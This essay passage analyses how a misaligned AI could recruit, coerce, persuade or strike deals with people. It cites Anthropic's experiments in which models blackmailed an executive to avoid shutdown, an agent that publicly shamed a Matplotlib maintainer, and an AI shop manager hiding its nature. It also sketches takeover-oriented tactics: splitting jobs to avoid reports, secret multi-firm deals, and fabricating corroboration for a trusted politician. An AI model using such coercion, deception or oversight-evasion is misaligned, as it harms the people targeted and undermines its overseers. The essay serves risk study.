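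*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) gives an extreme example, in which a robot convinces a human to follow its detailed instructions by promising to put him in charge of Earth once it rules the universe. No ordinary employer could match that offer, but by the time the robot could hand over Earth, it would no longer need him, and no court could enforce the promise. Small promises are easier to believe because an AI agent can build a record of keeping them, so promising most people a bonus at the end of the month would probably get more work out of them than promising a share of the world.

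To persuade someone to work, an agent must give them a reason they care about, so it may have to learn about their politics, religion, grievances or loneliness. Carlsmith mentions moral and ideological appeals, deception, and content that the system has carefully optimised. The recruit might believe they are helping a friend in trouble or driving a van for a charity. People who believe in a cause may work for nothing and accept risks that they would refuse for money. But they also like to meet one another and talk about the cause, which could expose an agent that needs secrecy, and a recruit who joined because of a lie may turn against whoever told it. It is also much easier to change someone's opinion in an experiment than to get them to give up their time.

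### Coercion

To coerce someone, an agent must know a secret of theirs or control something they can't bear to lose. It has to prove this to the victim, who must also believe that the agent will carry out the threat if they refuse and leave them alone if they comply. It is hard for software to show that it will leave them alone, since it could keep copies of the secret forever. Physical threats require people or machines to carry them out, so an agent with neither would have to recruit first. A threat also gives the victim a strong reason to find the agent and have it shut down. Coercion therefore seems better suited to getting one quick act than to getting months of skilled work.

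In experiments published in June 2025, Anthropic tested for that kind of quick act by placing 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In the main blackmail scenario, the model controlled a company's email account and had the goal of advancing American competitiveness. It learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair.

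Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. No one had instructed them to. Either the threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction could be enough to trigger the blackmail. When the researchers removed both, it almost disappeared.

Anthropic acknowledged that the set-up was highly artificial. The researchers closed off most of the gentler options and put the affair in a handful of emails where the model could hardly miss it. A model might reasonably have suspected a test, or treated the affair as a story detail it was supposed to use. However, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in only 6.5 percent of those where it stated that it was in a test. These statements don't prove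 what the model believed, but the difference makes it hard to dismiss the result as play-acting.

Anthropic has reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, and the Claude models released since then never blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. But the scenario was famous by then, and newer models are better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, it misbehaved more in some evaluations. The improvement over earlier models is probably real, but a score of zero on a well-known test can't show how large it is. The result also doesn't cover other developers' models, or a model that someone has retrained to be less scrupulous.

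In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project reserved such simple tasks for human newcomers. The agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his territory.

This was public shaming rather than blackmail, because the agent used no secret and made no private demand. Shambaugh still did not accept the code, and the agent later posted an apology. He estimated, though, that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. The agent's anonymous operator eventually came forward and denied telling it to attack him, but had given it a personality file that encouraged strong opinions and included an instruction not to back down. The agent seems to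 have come up with the attack itself, though the operator's file had made such behavior more likely.

To coerce someone, an agent has to find something to use against them, decide to use it, and get them to give in before anyone stops it. Anthropic's researchers supplied the compromising material and measured how often the model chose to use it. The 96 percent rate covers only that choice, because the executive was fictional and never had to reply. Nobody knows how often a real executive would give in, or would instead call the IT department, confess at home and have the system switched off. The experiments also don't show whether a model could find a usable secret among 50,000 ordinary emails. The Matplotlib agent did find its own material and act on it, but it failed, and one failure against a maintainer with little to lose is weak evidence about what would happen to someone more vulnerable.

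### Splitting a job

Few people would knowingly help a misaligned AI build itself a base, but an agent could divide the work so that nobody sees what it is for. Suppose it wants a room for three 10-kilowatt servers, with another 10 kilowatts for cooling. It has a little money and a registered company, which it describes as a small video-rendering business, and it pays a person to act as the company's director.

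| Person | What the agent asks for | What the person sees | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting agent | A small unit with a good power supply | A new video company that needs space | Wants references, identity documents and a meeting with the director |
| Electrician | Wiring for 40 kilowatts | A drawing, a deadline and a deposit | Finds that the building's supply is too small, or asks what the machines do |
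| Courier | Three crates delivered on Tuesday | Sealed boxes and an address | Nobody is there to let the courier in |

A 40-kilowatt load on a 400-volt, three-phase supply draws roughly 60 amps per phase. The electrician needs to know this figure but not what the servers are for, because the wiring is the same whether they render animation or run copies of an AI system, and the courier knows even less. For an extra fee, the electrician could open the door on Tuesday, put the machines in the rack and switch them on. The agent could then run them remotely.

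People often work without knowing the full details of what they are working on. Companies seldom tell couriers what is in the boxes they carry, and thousands of people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, helped enrich uranium during the Second World War without knowing that it was for a bomb. But the Oak Ridge workers lived and worked on a guarded site run by their own government in wartime, and an anonymous client has none of that authority.

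Splitting a job also creates work for the agent. Among n people there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs whose tasks might clash, or three pairs for three people and 45 for ten. If the workers never talk to one another, the agent has to spot each clash itself. The courier won't notice that the electrician has fitted the wrong sockets, and the electrician may not know that the crates are too wide for the door. A normal business would send a site manager to catch these problems. The agent could hire one, but the manager would then see the whole site.

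Hiring more workers also adds people who might report something odd. If each of n workers independently reports with probability p, the chance that nobody reports is (1 − p)ⁿ. With five workers who each have a 10 percent chance of reporting, the agent has a 59 percent chance of going unreported. If it divides the same job among 50 people and each becomes only a tenth as likely to report, that chance rises only to about 61 percent. Splitting the job helps only when each person's chance of reporting falls faster than the number of people rises. That is plausible for a server room that needs three ordinary trades, but much less so for a factory, whose size and purpose are hard to hide. Carlsmith makes a similar point about manufacturing and scientific research, which can require infrastructure that people notice.

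### Andon Market

The most detailed public record of an AI system managing people comes from a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna. Luna wrote the job advertisement, set the pay, and at first offered no benefit except a discount on merchandise. By Luna's count, more than 100 people applied. It rejected students who had no retail experience and interviewed around 20 people with its camera off. Some calls lasted five to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web, and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs recalled Luna offering jobs after about three minutes (Leib, 2026, *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*). Luna hired two people.

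Luna told applicants that it was an AI if they asked, but didn't always volunteer it. When a member of the Andon Labs team asked why, Luna replied that mentioning it in the listing would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". This omission was milder than GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker, but it still left some applicants puzzled about why the interviewer wouldn't show its face.

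People at Andon Labs handled several of the steps that an unsponsored agent would find hardest.

| Step | What Luna did | What people at Andon Labs did |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Chose the stock, ordered internet service and a security system | Signed the lease, opened bank and email accounts, provided the money |
| Recruiting | Advertised, screened, interviewed, made offers | Listed hiring among Luna's first priorities; say they did not intervene after that |
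| Employing | Set pay and working hours | Became the legal employer and guaranteed the wages |
| Managing | Wrote rules and schedules, gave instructions, watched through a camera | Did the shop work until staff arrived; approved large purchases |
| Dismissing | Gave warnings, arranged training, recommended dismissal | Told it to look for its own rules, reviewed its recommendation, carried it out |

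Accounts differ on whose idea the hiring was. Petersson told ABC News that Luna had decided it needed someone to open the shop each day, but the NBC News Clone report lists hiring among the team's initial instructions. Luna's own descriptions of its independence don't settle much either. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in its name, Luna claims to make dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. That may well be true, but Luna had also claimed to have signed the lease. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, however, Luna said Stamm had told it to stop deferring so many choices and make them itself.

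The August dismissal is the best test of how far Luna could act alone. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. The policy called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and allowed dismissal if the lateness continued. Luna recorded only six of the employee's 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. The employee once opened the shop 68 minutes late while working alone.

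Andon Labs later replayed the situation with other models. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reported that the most advanced ones reached the same decision as Luna, while weaker ones were more hesitant. So current models can decide to fire someone, at least once the question comes up. Luna's failure was that it didn't raise the question before Andon Labs did. Andon Labs has also kept replacing the model behind Luna. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened, and a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows that it was Claude Fable 5.2 by December.

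### Work it cannot see

Carlsmith describes how people usually deal with workers whose interests differ from theirs. If he hires a contractor named Bob, he pays Bob for the work, doesn't give him access to the company bank account, and relies on laws and social pressure to discourage theft. He argues that humans might control AI systems in similar ways. A hidden AI employer would find Bob harder to control, because it could withhold payment but couldn't easily sue him.

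The AI also has to check whether Bob did the work. Luna could examine still images from a security camera, and when it saw an employee using a phone during a quiet hour, it tightened the rules on phone use. The employee it later dismissed had also bought personal snacks on the company card and left the shop floor without permission. Cameras help show whether someone is there, but they are much less useful for judging the quality of the work.

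Some jobs are easy to check from a distance. The agent in the server-room example would know the machines worked as soon as they came online, and an electricity meter would show how much power they used. The agent could also ask for photographs of the wiring or pay a second electrician to inspect it. But a loose connection behind a panel might go unnoticed until it overheated, and two electricians who met on site might agree to tell the client everything was fine.

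Workers also know things that an agent doesn't. In an Andon Labs account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the Stockholm baristas told Mona that they couldn't cook its 120 eggs. Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. They could correct Mona because they knew what the café was for. An agent that hid the purpose of a job would lose this kind of help, so its mistakes would last longer.

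An agent that keeps too much authority for itself can find this just as costly. In June, two visitors to Luna's shop tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline, but the employee on duty couldn't take their money because nobody had authorised it. A secretive agent would be tempted to withhold authority throughout its operation, because workers need more information to make decisions.

### Loyalty and reports

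An AI can get people to work for it by paying them, even if they dislike AI. The artist who painted Luna's mural didn't know at first that the client was an AI, and called the experience "a bit demoralizing and depressing" after finding out. The artist disliked AI on principle but completed the mural as "just a worker trying to do a job". Felix Johnson, one of the shop's first employees, was more relaxed about having an AI manager. But by August, other workers were describing the experience as "nauseating and disgusting", according to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*.

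These reactions come from a handful of people in a publicised experiment, who had guaranteed wages and a human company to complain to. Workers for a hidden agent would have neither, but they might never learn that their employer was an AI. If they found out, some would leave and others would ask for more money. An agent could keep many of them by paying well and on time, as human employers with unpleasant businesses do. It would have more trouble getting them to use their initiative, cover for one another or keep quiet when journalists contact them.

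The mural painter talked to a journalist but asked for anonymity, fearing that Luna might retaliate. Nothing suggests that Luna had threatened anyone. Fear of AI systems could therefore keep some workers quiet without any attempt at coercion, though in this case the story still reached the news.

How much a report would harm the agent depends on how much the worker knows. A courier who tells the police about three heavy boxes gives them little to act on. The electrician could give them an address, the name of a company and a guess at what the equipment is for. Investigators could then reach the landlord, the director and the bank, and if the agent rents its computing, they could trace the payments to the company that hosts it. The agent could keep copies of itself elsewhere, but it couldn't move the servers without hiring someone to carry them. It could spread its equipment over ten small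 rooms so that no single report exposed everything, but it would then need ten leases and many more workers, any of whom might report it.

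## Persuading and manipulating people

People who agree with an AI system may help it without pay. Researchers have tested persuasion far more thoroughly than hiring or coercion, in controlled trials with more than 100,000 people. In a short text conversation, current models can shift people's opinions, often further than skilled humans can. But the shifts fade, and in the best test of everyday chatbot use they almost disappeared.

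### Persuasion and manipulation

Honest persuasion, unlike manipulation, gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested how much an AI system gains by manipulating people.

Researchers recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India and had Google's Gemini 3 Pro argue for one side of a choice about public policy, investments or health supplements. In one version, they told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it the same hidden goal but didn't ask for manipulation, and told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards that argued for one side.

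In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of its replies when told to, and in 8.8 percent when not told to. It changed more minds about policy than the cards did in both cases, and there was no detectable difference between the two. Explicit manipulation helped in a few other comparisons, such as getting people to switch supplements. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of mind, though the model may have used them mostly on people who were already resisting.

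A model with a hidden aim used manipulative tactics in about one reply in eleven without being asked to. But if those tactics often add little persuasive effect, an AI system seeking support could do nearly as well with ordinary arguments, which are much harder to object to.

### More facts at hand

Much of the recent work extends a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. In it, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the reasons each person had given. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average and had not recovered two months later.

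In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes conversations with AI persuasive. Their trials covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers told the models to use different strategies, including storytelling and moral appeals, and compared people's opinions afterwards with those of a control group. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for simply telling it to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

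Facts also mattered when the subject was a real election. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election in which about 2,300 Americans talked with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. In roughly six minutes, the pro-Harris model moved Trump supporters nearly four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved Harris supporters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar trials with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved around ten points towards that candidate.

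These shifts are larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements. When Lin and colleagues stopped the model from using facts, its effect fell by more than half, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. The model had a larger effect on views of a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where party loyalty mattered less, and raised support among sceptics by nearly 15 points. Participants in these trials knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the model didn't need to hide its purpose.

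*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest comparison with humans. The study tested several frontier models against ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, in text conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, the canvassers by 6.9 and the AI by 12.9.

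The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It produced an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Each AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers limited the AI to replies about as short and slow as the debaters', that number fell to about 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had practised for eight hours with a coaching tool.

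The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether the person thought their partner had lied, and false claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. In the 2025 trials, 62 percent of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

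This blurs the line between persuasion and manipulation. Each claim is a reason that someone could check, but hardly anyone can check 37 in 14 minutes, the median length of these conversations.

### Tailoring to the person

Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive in a trial published in 2025, after a preprint titled *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024). They had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some of the opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political leaning. With these facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human in 64 percent of the comparisons that had a winner. Without them, it was about as persuasive as a human. The team measured opinions only straight after the debate.

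Other trials have found little or no benefit from tailoring messages. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that GPT-4's tailored political messages were no more persuasive overall than its generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports the same for tailored messages on immigration and another policy issue. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that people found messages matching their politics more persuasive, but a large difference in ideology was associated with only about $2 more, out of a possible $100, for the politician using the matching message.

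In the 2025 trials across 707 issues, personal data added about 0.4 points on average and never more than one point. Given the size of those trials, Salvi's result is probably near the top of what basic facts about a person can add. An AI assistant with years of someone's private messages would have much better material, but none of these experiments tested this kind of access.

### Training for persuasiveness

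A developer can also train a system to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open Llama model from about six points to nine, matching the effect of a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

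Model size mattered less. Models given ten times as much computing in their initial training were only 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained them differently after that initial stage. Strong persuasion therefore doesn't require a frontier model, and developers may make a model more persuasive unintentionally, for example by rewarding answers that people find convincing.

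The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30 percent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

### Patience and scale

The canvassers in the 2026 trial earned £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £33. In a conversation of that length, the AI produced about 1,800 words, which would cost a few pence at ordinary commercial prices. This difference in cost matters because conversations are more persuasive than leaflets. In the 2025 trials, talking with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Campaigns with limited money used to have to choose between reaching many people and talking with each of them. With AI, they can largely do both, provided people are willing to talk.

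A chatbot can also keep bringing up the same subject for months. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to an AI assistant the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, some had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation.

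After eight weeks of the quiet campaign, participants' views on basic income had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had one open conversation about basic income at the end of the study, and their views moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that if the policy had been on a ballot, the quiet campaign would have changed the vote by one percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

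The hidden campaign mostly failed to reach people. The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had chosen a subject with many openings and later added features to create more. Low exposure doesn't fully explain the result, because users whose habits gave the assistant the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest but were no more persuaded. A few sentences about basic income in a chat about household bills may be too weak an argument to change people's minds, even when repeated.

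People also rated the assistant as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The instructions were deliberately cautious. Bolder ones might have had more effect, but would probably have driven away more users too.

### Long relationships

People may give more weight to advice from an AI system they have known for a long time. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some versions of the model had access to earlier conversations or to personal details from a survey. How close people felt to the AI depended more on repeated contact than on what information it had about them.

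Trust in the basic-income assistant also rose a little during the first four weeks. The assistant changed the views of people who trusted it by 0.060 standard deviations and those of other users by 0.021, but that difference could easily be chance. Twelve weeks is short compared with how long someone might rely on a good assistant. Nobody has tested how much influence an AI would have after giving someone sound advice for two years, and the strongest arguments that AI could be extremely persuasive depend on the answer.

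### How long the effects last

| Trial | Time since the conversation | How much of the effect was left |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | Two months | About all of it |
| Velez and colleagues, side experiment on attitudes to social media | Three weeks | About 60 percent |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, political issues | One month | 36 to 42 percent |
| Lin and colleagues, elections | More than a month | About a third |
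| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, AI against experts | Five to ten months | About 14 percent, or 1.9 points |

In the last of these follow-ups, the effect of the human persuaders (laypeople and experts together) had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero, so the AI's influence didn't fade any faster than theirs. Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer because these beliefs often rest on a few specific claims, and someone who learns that a claim is false has little reason to return to it. By contrast, people hear new arguments about tax or immigration every week.

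How long persuasion lasts would matter a great deal to an AI system seeking influence. A change of opinion that lasts a week is enough for a vote held a few days later, but not for a secret that someone has to keep for a year.

### From opinions to actions

People give up almost nothing when they change an opinion, but taking action requires time or money and may carry risks. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions and give money to the organisations behind them. The conversations took about seven minutes and, in the larger of the two experiments, raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

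The conversations' effect on people's opinions was almost uncorrelated with their effect on signatures (a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type). Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Helping people plan when and how they would act worked better. The conversations mostly changed the opinions of people who disagreed at the start, but mostly prompted action from people who already agreed. An AI system that needs helpers might therefore do better to look for existing sympathisers than to convert opponents.

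Signing a petition is also easy. When the researchers asked people to click a screen up to 100 times to raise more money, those who had talked with the AI clicked only 2.3 more times on average, and even that result depended on one of the eight causes.

Models can beat professionals at raising small sums. In the 2026 trial against experts, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while talking with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

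We can infer little from a result like this about whether an AI could persuade someone to rent it a warehouse or conceal a crime. Such requests give people reason to ask questions, consult a friend or change their minds overnight, and many require continued cooperation. Payment can work where persuasion fails, as with the artist who disliked AI but still finished the mural in Luna's shop.

### A small shift in a large electorate

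Voting takes little effort and is secret, so small changes of opinion matter more in elections. Suppose ten million people vote in a two-way election. Four million of them regularly use the same chatbot, and half of those users lean towards the candidate it quietly opposes. If the chatbot changes the votes of one percent of these two million people, as in the basic-income estimate, 20,000 of them switch sides. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 40,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points, which would reverse a result of 50.1 to 49.9 percent.

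An open conversation is much more powerful, but few people would choose to have one. If one percent of the same two million did, and 21 percent of them switched, the chatbot would gain only 4,200 votes. A weak influence on nearly everyone can therefore have a larger total effect than a strong influence on the few who will listen.

The one-point estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. Views on basic income are also easier to shift than party loyalty, and a rival chatbot with as many users could cancel the effect by supporting the other candidate. The example makes it plausible that a hidden campaign could decide a very close election, but it is not evidence that an AI could control elections in general.

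### Attachment to GPT-4o

In the trials, a model argued for a position that researchers had chosen. But people who are attached to a model may defend it without hearing any argument.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored the old model for paying customers. Users protested again when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in February 2026.

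Many protesters described a loss. One Japanese user in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared GPT-4o to "a friend of my heart" and wrote about crying all morning. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts, 27 percent expressed attachment or companionship. Other users had more practical complaints. Some had built their work around GPT-4o's behavior, and some objected that paying customers should be able to choose their tools.

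The protest became organised. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined about 57,000 posts and found that 6,262 were mainly about collective action and another 5,566 were mainly about users' rights and the governance of AI. These studies show that some users campaigned to keep a model available, and the first protests helped do so for about six more months. The studies can't show how common strong attachment was, because people who post about a model are hardly typical of its users.

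*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who saw a safety problem in the fact that a model that is good at emotional support can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. Users could also oppose the withdrawal of a dangerous model that its developer needed to shut down quickly. The developer could still withdraw the model, as OpenAI eventually withdrew its own, but it would anger customers and lose income.

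None of this research shows that GPT-4o sought its users' loyalty. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI trained it to give answers that people liked, and people became fond of it. OpenAI had already withdrawn one update to the model in April 2025 because it was too flattering, and blamed the problem partly on training that used customers' thumbs-up ratings.

A model that seeks users' loyalty should behave differently when its future is at stake. It might become warmer after learning that its developer plans to replace it, bring up its retirement unprompted, or ask users to complain. Researchers could test this by telling a model about its replacement in some conversations and not in others. A model that tried to bond with users may well succeed. Akbulut and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, in which chatbots designed to seek a relationship had some effect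 on users' attachment.

Users' loyalty can give a model influence even if the model never sought it. If companies keep popular models running for longer, the models that inspire the most devotion will tend to survive, whether or not they try to. Such loyalty isn't directed toward any goal of the model's, however. GPT-4o's admirers wanted it back, but nobody has shown that they would have hidden a server or lied to the police for it. A later system with its own aims could try to turn such devotion into that kind of help.

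### The dispute over extreme persuasion

Some people expect AI systems to become so persuasive that they could control much of what people do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) argues that superhuman persuasion is reasonably likely to come soon and would matter in many of the earliest routes to an AI takeover. But Linch thinks today's systems probably beat professionals only in experiments, as stated in an earlier essay, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*.

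Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies already had a superhuman persuasion tool, its effects should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, is also sceptical, and thinks real-world influence will be harder to achieve than experiments suggest. Participants in those experiments agreed to sit and read, but most voters are busy with other things.

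Tadepalli's argument is strong against claims of mass mind control. It is weaker against claims of small effects, because a one-point shift would be almost impossible to see in an election result, and people who run covert campaigns don't announce them. The basic-income trial is better evidence because it had a control group.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay published on an online AI safety forum, describes a scenario in which the AI already has its target's attention. A politician's AI adviser has been right about many surprising things. One day it falsely reports that a longtime human adviser is undermining the politician. A think-tank report, a colleague's remark and emails from voters all seem to confirm this, so the politician has good reasons to believe it, but each traces back to the same AI.

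An example with invented numbers shows how this could fool even a careful person. Suppose a politician thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the human adviser is disloyal. From experience, the politician expects the AI to report 90 percent of disloyal advisers and wrongly accuse 1 percent of loyal ones. If the AI reports the adviser, the politician's estimate should rise to 0.018/(0.018 + 0.0098), or about 65 percent. If an independent source with the same record agreed, the estimate should exceed 99 percent. But if the second source only repeats the AI, the estimate should stay at 65 percent. A politician who doesn't know that the second source is repeating the AI would wrongly become almost certain that the adviser is disloyal.

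The calculation also assumes that the AI's past record predicts how it will behave in this case. A misaligned system could be honest a thousand times and save its one lie for the decision that mattered most. A persuasion trial lasting 14 minutes, or even eight weeks, can't rule this out. The politician could, however, ask the adviser directly, order an investigation or consult a different AI, and the system might lose its position if one lie were exposed. Much of the danger here comes from dependence on a capable adviser, and the AI wouldn't need unusual skill with words.

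*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a more modest advantage in persuasion could be enough. An AI could choose several ambitious people and help them gain power, much as past leaders gained it by persuading others. A reader commenting on the essay imagines a likeable AI that wins the affection of a few talented people, who then do much of the work. This fits the evidence that models are best at mobilising people who already agree, and the AI would need to reach only dozens of people rather than millions.

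A small advantage in persuasion matters more when an AI can make many attempts. If it raises the chance that someone will help from 10 to 15 percent, the AI can expect three helpers instead of two from 20 people, and 150 instead of 100 from 1,000. But if the request is improper, each person asked also has a chance to report it. Similarly, citing successful leaders as evidence of the power of persuasion leaves out people who were just as persuasive and failed. Many of the leaders who succeeded also had a party, an army or a good deal of luck.

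The essay responds to a friend's view that competition for power works rather like an efficient market. The friend thought that an unusual gain in influence attracts rivals, and that people, unlike software, adapt to new tricks. The basic-income trial offers some support for this, since its users grew less keen on an assistant they found biased. Advertisers and politicians will also have persuasive AI. But rivals only protect people who hear from them, and an assistant that summarises someone's news and answers their messages could keep them from seeing the other side's case.

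Current evidence suggests that AI is unlikely to gain strong control over whole populations, at least through conversation alone. It is harder to rule out an AI manipulating people who rely on it as a trusted adviser, because the experiments provide little evidence about this. One defence is to check important claims with people and systems that don't depend on the same AI. But checking takes time, so an official who checks everything will work more slowly than a rival who trusts the AI.

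## Trade, deals and alliances with human groups

An AI system that can offer people something they already want doesn't have to change what they want. A company might want a better battery, and a government might want a weapon that its neighbour lacks. In return, the AI could ask for computing power, legal protection, or servers that its developer can't shut down. Companies and governments can provide far more of these things than the individuals an AI might hire. They also have lawyers and engineers who can check an offer before signing. But an offer can pass every check and still harm the groups that accept it, because the harm may depend on how many accept.

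### Ten firms and one offer

Suppose an AI system offers ten computing firms a new chip design. In return, each firm must let it use some servers and not ask what it runs on them. The design works, and every firm that accepts gains 2. If five or fewer accept, the AI still depends on its hosts. If six or more accept, it has enough servers to dictate terms to the whole industry, and each of the ten firms loses 5, including any that refused.

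A firm's best choice depends on what the other nine do.

| Other firms that accept | Payoff from accepting | Payoff from refusing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 2 | 0 | Accept |
| 5 | −3 | 0 | Refuse |
| 6 to 9 | −3 | −5 | Accept |

In game theory, an outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no firm could do better by changing only its own choice. When fewer than five firms have accepted, any other firm can gain 2 by joining. When exactly five have accepted, each of them would lose 2 by leaving and each of the others would lose 3 by joining, so no firm changes its choice. When six have accepted, each of them would do better by leaving, because that would bring the number back to five and avert the loss. When seven, eight or nine have accepted, one firm leaving would not avert the loss, and the remaining firms join until all ten have accepted, because they prefer −3 to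 −5. That outcome is also stable, since a firm that left alone would fall from −3 to −5.

The only stable outcomes are therefore those in which five firms accept or all ten do. If all ten refused, each would get 0, which is better than −3, but any one of them could then gain 2 by accepting.

Whether five or ten firms accept depends largely on whether they can see each other's decisions. If they decide one after another in public, and each expects the rest to reason carefully, the first five accept and the others refuse. If they decide in secret, each firm has to guess how many others will accept. Accepting leaves a firm 2 better off than refusing, unless exactly five others accept, in which case it leaves the firm 3 worse off. A firm should therefore accept unless it thinks the chance of exactly five others accepting is above 40 percent. If the other nine decide independently and are all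 equally likely to accept, that chance never exceeds 26 percent, whatever their likelihood of accepting. So all ten accept, and each loses 3.

An AI making such offers would want confidentiality clauses, which are common in business. It wouldn't have to lie, although telling each firm that it was the only one invited would help. Even if the offers were public, the AI could get more than five firms to accept by paying the sixth just over 5, enough to make up for the loss its acceptance would trigger. The remaining four would then do best to take the ordinary offer of 2.

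A penalty above 2 for accepting leads every firm to refuse, so nobody pays it. With a penalty of 3, a firm that accepts gets −1 when few others accept and −6 when many do, whereas refusing would get it 0 in the first case and 0 or −5 in the second. A penalty of 1 would leave both stable outcomes in place. If inspectors catch one offender in four, the penalty must exceed 8. An outright ban gives up the 10 that five firms could have gained between them without harm. Issuing five licences would keep that gain, but only if the regulator knew how many firms could accept before harm began.

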